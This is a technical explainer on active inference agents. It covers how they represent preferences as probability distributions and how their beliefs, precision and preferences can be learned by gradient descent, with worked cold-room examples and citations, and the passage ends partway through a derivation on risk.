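# Learning values and preferences by gradient descent in active inference agents

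## What is an active inference agent, and how does it represent what it wants?

Active inference is a theory of how agents perceive, learn and act. It grew out of neuroscience, mostly the work of Karl Friston at University College London, and researchers now also use it to build artificial agents, often small simulated ones. The agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings and tries to minimize a quantity called free energy, which rises when the model doesn't fit the sensory evidence. The agent can lower free energy by revising its beliefs, which is perception and learning, or by acting to make the evidence fit the model.

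The agent's goals are part of the same model. In reinforcement learning, the better-known approach, an agent learns which actions earn it the most of a numerical reward, and the designer sets the goal by choosing what to reward. The designer of an active inference agent instead writes down a probability distribution over outcomes (or over states of the world) that gives the wanted ones high probability. The agent then favours actions whose predicted results are close to that distribution. Most designers set the distribution once and don't change it. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) remark that these agents in general cannot learn what they should do, though they note exceptions. But a preference distribution consists of a handful of numbers, which a learning rule can adjust as it adjusts the rest of the model.

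### A model of a cold room

An agent is in a cold room, next door to a room that is probably warmer. It can't observe the temperature directly, but it has a sensor that reads "warm" or "cold" and is wrong one time in ten. The true temperature of the room is a hidden state, and the sensor reading is an observation, or outcome. The agent represents its beliefs about each as a probability distribution, which assigns every possibility a non-negative number such that the numbers add up to one. A belief of (0.75, 0.25) about the temperature means a 75% chance that the room is warm and a 25% chance that it is cold.

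A generative model ties these distributions together. It is the agent's account of how hidden states arise, how they change when it acts and how they produce observations. Formally it is a joint probability distribution over states and observations. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, lay out the standard version for worlds with finitely many states, and its parts go by letters:

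- A holds the probability of each observation given each hidden state. In the cold room it has a column for warm, (0.9, 0.1), and a column for cold, (0.1, 0.9), which is just the sensor's error rate.
- B holds the probability of passing from one state to the next, with a separate matrix for each action. If the agent stays, cold remains cold for certain. If it moves, it ends up somewhere warm with probability 0.75.
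- C is the preference distribution. Here it runs over the sensor's readings: warm 0.8, cold 0.2.

(There is also a D, for beliefs about the starting state, which in this case is simply "cold".)

The numbers in A and B are the agent's belief parameters. The agent uses them to forecast its readings under each policy, or sequence of actions, that it considers. If it stays, the room is cold and the sensor errs one time in ten, so the forecast for (warm, cold) readings is (0.1, 0.9). If it moves, the chance of a warm reading is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so the forecast is (0.7, 0.3). The agent now has a predicted distribution for each policy and one preferred distribution, all over the same two readings, and needs a way to compare them.

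The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of a distribution q from a distribution p:

D_KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) ln [ q(x) / p(x) ]

D_KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over all possible outcomes x, weighted by q(x). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. D_KL(q ‖ p) and D_KL(p ‖ q) are generally different. D_KL(q ‖ p) grows large when q assigns substantial probability to an outcome that has almost no probability under p.

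### Free energy of the past

Variational free energy, F, concerns observations that the agent already has. Start with the surprise of an observation o, which is −ln P(o): the less probable the observation under the generative model, the bigger the surprise. Calculating it exactly means summing over every hidden state, and every sequence of them, that could have produced o, and in a large model nobody can do that. So the agent keeps an approximate belief Q(s) about the hidden state and computes

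F = Σ Q(s) ln [ Q(s) / P(o, s) ] = D_KL[ Q(s) ‖ P(s|o) ] − ln P(o)

The left-hand form contains only quantities the agent has, while the right-hand form shows why a small F is desirable. Since a divergence cannot be negative, F is never less than the surprise, and the two are equal only when Q is the exact Bayesian posterior P(s|o).

Suppose the agent has moved next door, its belief is (0.75, 0.25), and the sensor reads "cold". The model gave that reading a probability of 0.3, so the surprise is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20 nats. Bayes' rule lowers the belief in warm from 0.75 to 0.25. Keeping the old belief would give an F of 1.75, while updating correctly lowers F to 1.20, the minimum that a change in belief can achieve. In practice, the agent reaches this minimum by gradient descent on F. The agent uses its preferences when it looks ahead, not in this calculation.

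### Free energy of the future

No observation has arrived yet when an agent compares policies, so it averages over the observations it predicts. The result is the expected free energy of a policy, G(π), and lower is better:

G(π) = risk + ambiguity − expected information gain

Risk is D_KL[ Q(o|π) ‖ C ], the divergence of the forecast from the preferences. Ambiguity is how uncertain the observations would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. It is the entropy of the observations, −Σ p ln p, computed for each state and averaged over the states the policy is expected to lead to. A room where the sensor reads at random would have an ambiguity of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about A and B by seeing what happens, so a policy it has hardly tried gets some credit for that alone. Torresan and colleagues write it as two terms, one for each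 matrix.

Torresan and colleagues measure risk over hidden states, whereas the cold-room example uses readings. Da Costa and colleagues show that risk over states exceeds risk over outcomes by a divergence term, which they assume is small when they switch from one to the other.

Assume the agent in the cold room already knows A and B, so it has nothing to learn about them. The risk of staying is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2), about 1.15 nats. The risk of moving is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2), about 0.03 nats.

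To get from scores to a choice, the agent passes them through a softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities:

P(π) = exp(−γ G(π)) / Σ exp(−γ G(π′))

The sum runs over all the policies π′ that the agent considers. The positive number γ is the policy precision.

| Policy | Forecast (warm, cold) | Risk | Ambiguity | G | Probability at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.146 | 0.325 | 1.471 | 0.25 |
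| Move | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.028 | 0.325 | 0.353 | 0.75 |

The sensor is equally unreliable in warm and cold rooms, so ambiguity is the same for both policies and cancels. Risk alone decides, and the agent moves with probability of about 0.75. With γ at 4 it would move 99 times in 100, and with γ at 0.25 only 57 times in 100. (Full implementations also subtract, for each policy, the variational free energy of past observations under it, which favours policies that fit what has happened so far. At the first step of this example there is nothing to fit.)

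G can also be split another way, and both versions are common. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, show that risk plus ambiguity equals minus the expected log preference, minus the information that the observations should give about the hidden state. For moving, the expected log preference is −0.639 and the information is 0.286 nats, so G is 0.639 − 0.286 = 0.353, as before. Risk plus ambiguity therefore already includes curiosity about the hidden state, and subtracting it again would count it twice. Only curiosity about A and B needs a separate term.

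That hidden curiosity affects what the agent does even when it doesn't care about the temperature. With flat preferences, (0.5, 0.5), it still moves with probability 0.57, because it can learn something only by going next door. Sajid and colleagues consider it one of the framework's advantages that agents without any preferences still behave sensibly.

Ignorance also lowers risk, which is less desirable. If the agent didn't know what was next door and forecast (0.5, 0.5), the risk of moving would be 0.22, still only a fifth of the risk of staying. A vague forecast is closer to a sharply peaked preference than a confident forecast of the wrong outcome is. In a simulated maze of nine tiles, Torresan and colleagues found that some agents gave favourable risk scores to routes that never reached the goal, because the agents had seldom tried those routes and were unsure where they led. A policy's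 risk depends on both the agent's beliefs and its preferences, so a change in either can change what the agent does.

The definition of G is more of a choice than that of F, which has a standard derivation from probability theory. Sajid and colleagues argue that an agent which minimises free energy must expect itself to pick policies that do so, but they acknowledge that this leaves open how to construct the free energy of the future. Some researchers have proposed a version of G without the ambiguity term. Sajid and colleagues do not use it because they want to model creatures that seek information, and agents using that version do not.

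### Value as a prior belief

The idea of writing goals as probabilities took shape in a series of papers between 2009 and 2012. In *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009) proposed specifying good behaviour by a distribution of desired states instead of a reward. They tested this on the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must back up one hill to gather enough speed to climb another. They first built a training environment whose forces carried the car to a parking place at the top of the hill, and let the agent experience 16 trials of it without acting. Then they removed those forces and let the agent act. It had learned to expect to reach the top of the hill, and it drove the car to fulfil that expectation. The agent thus acquired its goal by ordinary learning, from an environment designed to teach it that goal.

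*Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* (2011) returned to the same car and gave the agent a cost function, but the agent learned no values. The fullest statement came in *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012), which identified value with log evidence, the negative of surprise. In its model, the goal is a vector c that holds the prior probability of the final state. Costly states have low prior probability, and the agent avoids them because they would surprise it. *A neuro-inspired computational framework for AGI* (2026) still contrasts goals as prior beliefs with the external reward signals of reinforcement learning.

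Minimising free energy does not by itself produce goal-directed behaviour, according to Torresan and colleagues, so somebody has to supply a preference distribution. The agent in the cold room believes, correctly, that the room will stay cold. If its only aim were to avoid surprise, it should sit still, or better yet find a dark closet where nothing ever happens. Friston and colleagues reported in 2009 that people they knew invariably raised this objection, and they replied that dehydration or low blood sugar would surprise the agent sooner or later. That reply works for animals, because evolution has settled which states count as surprising for them, but a simulated agent does not get thirsty. "Belief" is also a slightly unfortunate word for the preference distribution, C, because the agent does not use it to forecast anything, even though it is a prior in the mathematics. Da Costa and colleagues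 come closer when they describe it as an optimism bias built into the model.

They also suppose that learning cannot change some preferences. On their account, humans have a built-in preference for a body temperature of around 37 °C, held with infinite precision, so no experience can shift it. Experience can shift the cold-room agent's 0.8 unless a designer prevents it.

### Preferences and rewards

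Translating between the two languages takes one line. Given a reward r(o) for each outcome, the matching preference distribution is

C(o) = exp(r(o)) / Σ exp(r(o′))

and going back, r(o) = ln C(o) plus any constant. A reward of 1.39 for a warm reading and 0 for a cold one gives exactly (0.8, 0.2), because 1.39 is the logarithm of 4. Numbers that enter a softmax like this are logits, and they are one way of storing preferences. Another is a pair of running tallies, such as 8 and 2, that the agent divides by their total. Either way these are the preference parameters, the numbers that a learning rule would have to change.

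Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing in either framework. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged in reinforcement learning, but in active inference it turns odds of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1. C then moves from (0.8, 0.2) to about (0.94, 0.06), and the agent gives more weight to warmth relative to information.

Preferences translate so easily into rewards that one could fairly suspect active inference has only renamed the reward function. Sajid and colleagues grant that the distinction is "in one sense" false. Torresan and colleagues go further and say the similarity is more than a matter of terminology. In larger applications, programmers commonly give the agent the environment's reward as another observation and mark high values of it as preferred. The two approaches also share design problems. A hard preference, which puts nearly all the probability on one state,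 corresponds to a sparse reward, and a soft preference corresponds to a dense reward. A series of intermediate targets corresponds to reward shaping in reinforcement learning.

These choices made a large difference in the maze experiment, where ten agents of each kind trained for 200 episodes. All ten agents with hard preferences and a separate target for every step reached the goal in every episode from the eighth on, though they stuck to one route. Agents with a single unchanging preference distribution failed more often but eventually discovered all six routes.

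Sajid and colleagues reply that matching a distribution differs from maximising a reward. A maximiser would spend all its time in the best state, whereas a matcher visits states in proportion to their preferred probability. The cold room example shows the difference, though by a small margin. A third policy, sitting by a heater, would make warmth certain. With the same sensor, the forecast readings are (0.9, 0.1), so a reward maximiser would choose this policy. But its risk is 0.037, slightly worse than the 0.028 of moving next door, because the agent prefers 80 percent warm readings and would get 90. By staying at the heater, the agent would also give up the chance to learn whether the other room is warm.

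This difference shrinks as preferences get stronger. With C at (0.99, 0.01), the heater is clearly preferred, at 0.14 against 0.78. The difference also depends on the source of the uncertainty. If all of it lay in the sensor and none in the state of the room, the observations would carry no information about the state. G would then reduce to minus the expected log preference, and minimising it would be reward maximisation with log preference as the reward. Torresan and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Da Costa and others that, for tasks of limited length, a suitably recursive form of planning by expected free energy does maximise reward. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that some reinforcement learning algorithms also match distributions, so matching does not cleanly distinguish active inference from reinforcement learning.

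Friston and colleagues replied differently in 2012, arguing that some prior beliefs about movement, as in walking or handwriting, have a rotational component that no value function over states can produce. This seems right, but it concerns priors over whole trajectories. A simple distribution over outcomes, such as (0.8, 0.2), always has a logarithm, which is a reward function.

So the suspicion looks correct about C but mistaken about G, which includes curiosity as well as C. A designer who can write the wrong reward can also write the wrong C, and the algebra above converts one mistake into the other. This makes it hard to accept, as it stands, Sajid and colleagues' claim that active inference "bypasses" the problem of badly specified rewards by using prior preferences.

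### What "value" refers to

The literature uses "value" for several quantities, and an agent "learning its values" may refer to any of them. Sometimes the word means the agent's preferences, ln C, whose average under a forecast is called extrinsic value. Sometimes it means the score of a policy, −G, which can change while C stays the same. For example, if the agent learns that the room next door has lost its heating, moving there becomes a worse policy, even though the agent's preference for warmth hasn't changed.

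The 2009 paper by Friston and colleagues suggested that the brain chemical dopamine might encode the value of a prediction error, meaning its precision, rather than an error in predicted value, as the usual theory holds. Da Costa and colleagues tie dopamine specifically to the precision γ, the agent's confidence in its choice of policy. The agent can adjust γ by gradient descent, just as it adjusts its beliefs. It makes sense, then, to group γ with the preference parameters as "value parameters", since together they determine how the agent ranks policies and how strongly it favors the best one.

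An observer who sees only what the agent does may be unable to tell whether it wants warmth strongly, or wants it mildly and chooses with great confidence. For example, an agent with weaker preferences, (0.6, 0.4), and a precision of about 2.1 would also leave the cold room with probability 0.75. Friston and colleagues cite a more general result, the complete class theorem. Any admissible decision rule (roughly, one that no alternative beats in every situation) is optimal for at least one pair of prior beliefs and cost function, and there may be more than one such pair.

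## How does the agent learn its beliefs by descending free energy?

Gradient descent finds a low point of a function, here the free energy F, by small steps. The gradient lists how fast F would rise if each adjustable number went up a little, and the learner repeatedly moves every number slightly in the direction that lowers F. An active inference agent adjusts several sets of numbers this way, at different speeds. Its beliefs about the current state and its policy precision settle within moments of each observation. The belief parameters, A and B, change more slowly, usually once at the end of a trial.

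### Beliefs about the hidden state

Put the agent in an unfamiliar room with a cheaper sensor, which reads "warm" nine times in ten when the room is warm but also two times in ten when it is cold. The agent considers both temperatures equally likely, and the sensor reads "warm". Let q_i be the agent's belief in state i, p_i its prior belief, and L_i the probability of this reading in that state. Then p is (0.5, 0.5), L is (0.9, 0.2), and

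F = Σ q_i (ln q_i − ln p_i − ln L_i)

∂F/∂q_i = 1 + ln q_i − ln p_i − ln L_i

Beliefs must add up to one, so raising one means lowering the other. F is lowest where the slope is the same for both states, because otherwise the agent could lower F by shifting some belief from the state with the larger slope to the other. Equal slopes mean that ln q_i differs from ln(p_i L_i) by the same constant for every state, so q_i is proportional to p_i L_i, which is Bayes' rule. The two products are 0.45 and 0.10, so the belief in warm is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82.

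To reach this point by descent, Da Costa and colleagues give each state a score v_i. The agent lowers the score by a step size κ times the slope, then converts the scores into beliefs with a softmax:

v_i ← v_i − κ ∂F/∂q_i, then q = softmax(v)

With two states, only the log odds, ln(q_warm/q_cold), matter. Each step closes a fraction κ of the gap between the current log odds and the correct value, ln 4.5. At κ = 0.25, the belief in warm goes from 0.50 to 0.59, 0.66, 0.70 and 0.74, and after sixteen steps it is within 0.003 of the correct belief. F falls from 0.86 to 0.60 nats, which is the surprise of the reading. At κ = 1, the agent reaches the correct belief in a single step.

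F is bowl-shaped here, so the agent can't get stuck before it reaches the minimum. This is no longer guaranteed when the agent tracks several moments at once. Its belief about each moment then depends on the reading at that moment, on its belief about the moment before (through B) and on its belief about the moment after. The agent can therefore use a clear reading now to revise its belief about an earlier moment when the reading was ambiguous. But most agents save computation by treating their beliefs about different moments as independent.

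Suppose a room is either warm or cold and stays the same from one moment to the next 99 times in 100. An agent with no temperature reading should give warmth a probability of 0.5 at both moments. But if it treats its beliefs about the two moments as independent, F has two low points, one where the agent is 98.9 percent sure of warmth at both moments and one where it is equally sure of cold, because confidence about each moment increases confidence about the other. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2017), in *Active Inference: A Process Theory*, acknowledge that the independence assumption produces overconfidence and describe a remedy based on belief propagation, a message-passing method that is exact for a simple chain of moments like this one.

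### Policy precision

The agent also infers which policy it is pursuing. This sounds odd, since one would expect it to know, but in active inference a policy is one more hidden quantity with a prior and a posterior. The prior P(π) is the softmax of −γG from the cold-room example. The posterior Q(π) also takes into account how well each policy explains what has happened so far. F contains the divergence of Q from P, and writing out P gives

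D_KL[ Q ‖ P ] = Σ Q(π) ln Q(π) + γ E_Q[G] + ln Z, where Z = Σ exp(−γ G(π))

E_Q[G] is the average expected free energy of the policies, weighted by Q. Only the last two terms contain γ. The derivative of ln Z is −E_P[G], the same average weighted by P with its sign reversed. Leaving out any prior on γ itself, and holding Q fixed,

dF/dγ = E_Q[G] − E_P[G]

If the agent infers better policies (lower in G) than it expected, the derivative is negative and descent raises the precision γ. In the cold room, G was 1.47 for staying and 0.35 for moving, and at γ = 1 the prior gave moving a probability of 0.75, so E_P[G] is 0.63. If the agent finds itself walking through the door and becomes 95 percent sure that it is moving, E_Q[G] falls to 0.41, the derivative is −0.22, and one step of size 1 raises γ to 1.22. If the door jams and the agent becomes 95 percent sure that it is staying, the derivative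 is 0.79 and the same step lowers γ to 0.21.

A second jammed door would push γ below zero, and the agent would then favour its worst policies. A run of good news would raise γ without limit. A prior on γ prevents both. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues track the inverse precision, β = 1/γ, and add the same difference to its prior value. Starting from β = 1, a first pass gives a γ of 1.28 for the open door and 0.56 for the jammed one.

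The agent already learns one of its value parameters by ordinary gradient descent on the free energy F. What it learns depends on its preferences, because the expected free energy G includes risk, which measures how far predicted outcomes diverge from preferred ones.

### Learning A and B by counting

So far the agent has known how reliable its sensor is. If it doesn't know, it needs a belief about A, and the usual form is a Dirichlet distribution, which is a set of running tallies. Counts of 9 and 1 in the warm column say that the agent expects "warm" readings in a warm room nine times in ten, and that it holds this view about as firmly as if it had seen ten readings. Counts of 900 and 100 express the same expectation much more firmly. After a trial the agent updates the table of counts, a, by

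a ← a + Σ o ⊗ s

The vector o has a 1 for the reading that occurred and a 0 for the other, s is the belief about the hidden state, and ⊗ multiplies the two into a table. The sum runs over the moments of the trial. Each reading adds one count, which the agent divides among the columns in proportion to how likely it thinks each state was.

Take counts of (9, 1) for a warm room and (2, 8) for a cold one, which match the cheap sensor, and the belief of 0.82 from above. The "warm" reading turns the columns into (9.82, 1) and (2.18, 8). The expected chance of a "warm" reading rises from 0.90 to 0.908 in a warm room and from 0.20 to 0.214 in a cold one. (Strictly, an agent that is unsure of A uses the average of ln A to infer the state, not the logarithm of the average. With counts this small it would have believed 0.85 instead of 0.82.)

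The agent learns B the same way, but it counts transitions instead of readings and weights each one by the probability of the policy that led to it. Suppose its counts for moves out of a cold room are 3 to a warm room and 1 to a cold one, which gives the 0.75 chance of warmth in the original example. It moves, its original sensor reads "warm", and it is now 96 percent sure that the new room is warm. The counts become 3.96 and 1.04, and the expected chance of warmth after a move rises to 0.79.

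The agent divides the counts according to its own beliefs, so a mistaken belief about the state also corrupts the counts. If it is wrongly convinced that a cold room is warm, it will add the "cold" readings to the warm column and conclude that the sensor is unreliable. This is a reason to wait until the end of the trial to update the counts, when later evidence may have corrected the earlier beliefs.

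The counts never shrink under this rule, so each new reading matters less than the last. The eleventh reading can move an expected probability by at most a tenth or so, the thousandth by at most a thousandth. Da Costa and colleagues think this is fine as long as the environment stays fairly constant. (An agent in a changing one has to forget old counts.)

### In what sense counting is a gradient method

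Adding one to a tally doesn't look like descending anything. But Da Costa and colleagues derive the rule from a gradient. They differentiate F with respect to the average log probabilities that the counts imply, and get

∇F = a − a_prior − Σ o ⊗ s

where a_prior holds the counts before the trial. The gradient vanishes exactly when a equals the old counts plus the new ones. A small step against it moves the counts part of the way there, and a step of size 1 completes the update.

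The natural gradient justifies taking the gradient with respect to average log probabilities and then using it to change counts. Ordinary gradient descent treats a change of 0.1 in a parameter as equally large everywhere, even though the same change can alter one probability distribution much more than another. *Stochastic Variational Inference* (Hoffman et al., 2012) gives the example of two bell curves with a spread of 10,000 and centres 10 apart, which are almost the same distribution, while two with a spread of 0.01 and centres 0.1 apart barely overlap. The natural gradient measures a step by how much the distribution changes. It is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the distribution is to each parameter.

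Each distribution in the family that includes the Dirichlet and the categorical has two equivalent descriptions, by natural parameters (here the counts) and by expectation parameters (here the average log probabilities). Khan (2025), in *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes*, shows that the ordinary gradient with respect to the expectation parameters equals the natural gradient with respect to the natural parameters. Da Costa and colleagues' gradient is therefore a natural gradient on the counts, although they don't present it as one.

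The ordinary gradient on the counts behaves differently. If the agent starts again from (9, 1) and sees a "warm" reading in a room it knows to be warm, a natural-gradient step of size 1 gives (10, 1), while an ordinary gradient step of size 1 gives about (9.01, 0.89). Both steps raise the expected probability of "warm" to about 0.91, but the ordinary step does so by removing about a tenth of a "cold" reading that the agent really had, which leaves it less sure of A than before. Many ordinary steps would eventually reach (10, 1) too.

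Hoffman and colleagues show that a natural-gradient step of length one is equivalent to the closed-form update. Khan proves that one such step reproduces Bayes' rule from any starting point if the model is conjugate, meaning that the posterior has the same mathematical form as the prior. The state update follows the same pattern, with the scores v as natural parameters and the beliefs q as expectation parameters, so a step of κ = 1 reached 0.82 immediately.

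But counting is exact only for a given belief about the states. When the agent has to work out both the states and A, it alternates between updating its belief about the states with A fixed and updating A with that belief fixed. Hoffman and colleagues note that this procedure is guaranteed to find a local optimum, which may not be the best one. For large datasets, they take a smaller step based on a random sample of the data, setting the new parameters to a weighted average of the old ones and those estimated from the sample.

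### Do neurons do this?

Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues propose that neurons carry out this descent. In their account, the firing rate of a group of neurons encodes the probability of a state, and the voltage across the cell membranes encodes the logarithm of that probability. The gradient of the free energy F is then the current that changes the voltage, and the softmax plays the role of the S-shaped curve that relates voltage to firing in standard models of neural populations. Learning by counting resembles Hebbian plasticity, in which the connection between two neurons strengthens when both are active together. They also link precision to dopamine, because the update to precision depends on whether things look better or worse than expected.

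They tested the idea by simulating a rat in a T-shaped maze, where a cue tells it which arm holds the food. The simulated signals showed several patterns seen in recordings of real brains, including a weaker response to repeated events and a burst of dopamine that moved from the food to the cue as the rat got used to where the food was. The researchers didn't tune the model to produce these effects, which counts in its favour. But they call the likeness to real recordings "at best metaphorical" and warn against taking their assignment of variables to brain areas too seriously. When a reviewer remarked that a good theory should also specify what it forbids, the researchers answered that they would not meet that challenge in the paper.

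Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) show in *Neural dynamics under active inference* that active inference's softmax update for state beliefs is approximately natural gradient descent, which takes the steepest route down as measured by change in the distribution. Changing information takes energy, so they argue that a short route should reduce the energy a brain uses. They worried that small differences between the softmax update and natural gradient descent might add up over many steps. That worry seems unnecessary for very small steps, since halving the step size quarters the discrepancy at each step and only doubles the number of steps, but their simulated agents used steps of 0.25. With 128 agents over 24 trials, the two methods' paths were almost the same length on average. Active inference's path was usually the shorter one in the T-maze and the longer one in a task about learning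 an abstract rule. In a minority of trials, both paths were much longer than the shortest possible path.

These results compare one algorithm with another and include no data from real neurons. The researchers say that the simulated responses still need empirical validation. Validating them would require identifying the generative model that an animal uses, then choosing among several approximations to F, each of which predicts different responses. A mismatch with the data would be hard to attribute to the theory, because the chosen model or approximation could be wrong instead.

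The label "natural gradient descent" adds little support by itself for the claim that agents learn by descending free energy. *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (2024) applies the label to a broad class of learning rules, including noisy ones that lower a loss only on average, given a suitable way of measuring distance. Da Costa and Parr's group make a more specific claim because they choose the Fisher measure in advance. Still, evidence that synapses change in a way that reduces some error would not show that the error is free energy.

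### Agents built from neural networks

Tables of counts work for a room with two temperatures, but not for a robot with a camera. Deep active inference agents replace the tables with neural networks. A decoder takes the place of A and predicts the image from the hidden state. A transition network takes the place of B and predicts the next state from the current one and the action. An encoder replaces the descent on state beliefs: it receives the image and outputs a belief directly, usually the mean and spread of a bell curve for each hidden variable. All three train on the same bound as before, here written for one time step:

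F = D_KL[ q(s_t | o_t) ‖ p(s_t | s_t−1, action) ] − E_q[ ln p(o_t | s_t) ]

The first term measures how far the encoder's belief is from the transition network's prediction, and the second measures how badly the decoder reconstructs the image. In each training step, the encoder produces a mean and a spread. The program scales random noise by the spread and adds it to the mean to get a sample, which the decoder turns into an image. Because the noise is generated independently of the networks, the sample is a smooth function of the encoder's output. Backpropagation (the standard method for computing gradients in neural networks) can therefore compute the gradient of F with respect to every weight, through the decoder and the sample. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce F and repeats the process over many batches of experience.

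This scales to images, but the agent loses several advantages of exact updates. The encoder has to produce a good belief in one pass for every image, so it learns a general mapping from images to beliefs, whereas descent would solve each case separately. For example, suppose an encoder sees only the temperature reading and trains in a building where half the rooms are warm. It learns that a "warm" reading means the room is warm with probability 0.82. In a building where one room in ten is warm, the correct probability is 0.33, but the encoder still gives 0.82 until it retrains, which leaves F half a nat above its minimum. Designers can reduce this problem by also giving the encoder the transition network's prediction.

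With an ordinary network, the agent also loses track of how much evidence it has. Counts of (9, 1) and (900, 100) both give 0.9, and the network stores something like the 0.9 without the total. The part of G that rewards learning about A and B needs that total, so designers have to find a substitute, such as training several networks and sending the agent where they disagree. A network's weights also depend on the step size and on the order in which the data arrive, which doesn't affect counts once the beliefs about states are given. Recent experience can overwrite older experience. And because the second term of F covers the whole image, a network may use its capacity on the wallpaper and blur a small thermometer.

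Khan describes a learning rule that recovers some of this by keeping a probability distribution over the weights and updating it with natural gradients. Each step resembles Bayes' rule, though learning takes many steps. Researchers have scaled such methods to networks as large as GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

Recent software makes it easier to combine the two styles. Version 1.0.0 of pymdp, an open-source Python package for agents with finitely many states, moved to JAX, a library that can differentiate whole programs automatically. Heins's *Announcement* lists inference, planning, learning and action selection as differentiable in the new version. According to pymdp's *Release Notes*, users can therefore train a neural encoder around an otherwise tabular agent, or fit an agent's parameters to the recorded choices of people or animals. Learning A inside the agent still requires a prior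 set of counts. Neither document reports an experiment in which an agent learned better because the whole loop was differentiable. *A Hardware-oriented Approach for Efficient Active Inference Computation and Deployment* (2025) criticises pymdp for generating irregular computations that are hard to speed up in hardware, a drawback on small devices, and proposes to restructure them.

A program that can differentiate the agent's planning as well as its perception can compute a gradient for any number that planning uses, including those that define the preference distribution.

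## Which gradients can change the preferences, and where do they push them?

Several objectives could supply a gradient for an agent's preferences. The agent can fit its preferences to what it has experienced, change them to lower the risk of a policy, or update them by descending the same F that trains its beliefs. A designer can also impose an objective from outside. All four gradients change the same few numbers, but in different directions.

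To take a gradient, write the preference distribution C as p = softmax(c), where c is a list of logits, one for each outcome. In the cold room, c = (1.39, 0) gives (0.8, 0.2). Only the difference between the two logits matters, and this difference is the log odds of warm to cold. If logit i goes up a little, the log probability of outcome j changes at the rate

∂ ln p_j / ∂c_i = 1 − p_i if i = j, and −p_i otherwise

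It follows that for any target distribution t, the loss −Σ t_j ln p_j has the gradient p − t. Descent raises the logit of every outcome that has more probability under t than under p, lowers the logit of those that have less, and stops when p equals t. This is a standard result for a softmax, but the gradients of risk and of F with respect to c, and all the cold-room numbers, were worked out for this report and do not come from a published source.

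### Fitting preferences to experience

The simplest objective fits the preferences to past readings, as one would fit a forecast. The loss for one reading is −ln p(o), and its gradient is p − o, where o is the same vector of ones and zeros as in the count update for A. After a "cold" reading, the gradient is (0.8, 0.2) − (0, 1) = (0.8, −0.8), and a step of size 0.5 lowers the preference for warmth from 0.80 to 0.64. A "warm" reading would have raised it only to 0.83, because that reading was already probable under p. If the agent never leaves the cold room, where nine readings in ten are "cold", its preferences drift to (0.1, 0.9) and then fluctuate around those values.

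If the agent stores its preferences as counts instead of logits, it adds each reading to those counts, as it does when it learns A. Suppose it starts with 8 for "warm" and 2 for "cold", a preference of 0.8 for warmth. Ten readings, nine of them "cold", change the counts to 9 and 11 and lower the preference to 0.45. A hundred readings in the same proportion would lower it to 0.16. If the designer had written the same initial preference as 800 and 200, those hundred readings would have lowered it only to 0.74. Larger starting counts slow the change, but enough experience outweighs any finite count.

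*The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) describes rewards in active inference as sensory states that the agent aims to visit frequently. When preferences are fitted to the agent's experience, the agent instead prefers a state because it has visited it frequently. This can be useful when someone arranges which states the agent visits. Friston and colleagues (2009), for example, first built an environment that carried a mountain car to the hilltop, so the car learned to expect to be there. Without such an arrangement, the agent learns to prefer the states it already visits most often.

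Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, give a reason to think that the rule rests on a confusion. An active inference agent has two distributions over observations. The marginal likelihood is how probable each observation is under the generative model. The preference distribution, on their account, is a target and not part of that model. Many papers write both as P(o), and Champion and colleagues warn that readers can mistake one for the other. An agent that fits its preferences to its readings builds this mistake into its learning. In the long run, its preferences match the frequencies it can already predict from A and B, so C adds no further information.

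They also ask whether preferences learned with Dirichlet counts, as in a 2021 study by Sajid and others, are compatible with A, since a preference over readings may not correspond to any preference over hidden states. In their example, the sensor is right only six times in ten and the agent prefers "warm" readings with probability 0.8, as in the cold room. To produce that preference, the agent would have to prefer a warm state with probability 2 and a cold one with probability −1, which are not valid probabilities. With the cold room's better sensor, 0.8 for "warm" readings corresponds to 0.875 for warm states, and any preference for "warm" readings between 0.1 and 0.9 is possible.

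Fitted preferences seem to be compatible with A in the long run, but not always before then. The readings come from real states through a real sensor, so their long-run frequencies are compatible with A if A is accurate. But an agent that starts with almost no counts and sees three "warm" readings in a row will give "warm" a preferred probability close to 1, which no mixture of warm and cold rooms could produce. Champion and colleagues point out that ordinary agents work perfectly well with preferences over readings alone. Problems arise when one agent needs preferences over both readings and states, or when someone wants to translate between the two.

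Usually the agent isn't locked in. What it experiences depends on what it does, which depends in turn on what it prefers. Suppose every trial starts in the cold room with the original choice between staying and moving, and the agent takes one reading afterwards. If x is its preference for warmth, its chance of moving and its resulting share of "warm" readings are

P(move) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ [0.286 + 0.6 ln(x / (1 − x))]))

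share of "warm" readings = 0.1 + 0.6 P(move)

The 0.286 is the information that moving yields about the hidden state. At x = 0.8 and γ = 1, the agent moves three-quarters of the time and gets "warm" readings 55 percent of the time. Because 55 percent is less than 80 percent, x falls. The agent then moves less often, which lowers x further, until x settles at 0.41. There the agent still moves about half the time, but it now does so for the information.

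A more decisive agent, with γ = 4, has two resting points. Its preference for warmth settles at 0.67 if it starts above roughly 0.35, and at 0.11 if it starts below that. So two agents with the same learning rule in the same building can develop opposite preferences because their starting preferences differ slightly. Researchers have tried fitting preferences to experience in a few simulations.

### Lowering risk by changing the preferences

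A policy's risk splits into two sums, one over its forecast q alone and one that also involves the preferences p:

risk = Σ q ln q − Σ q ln p

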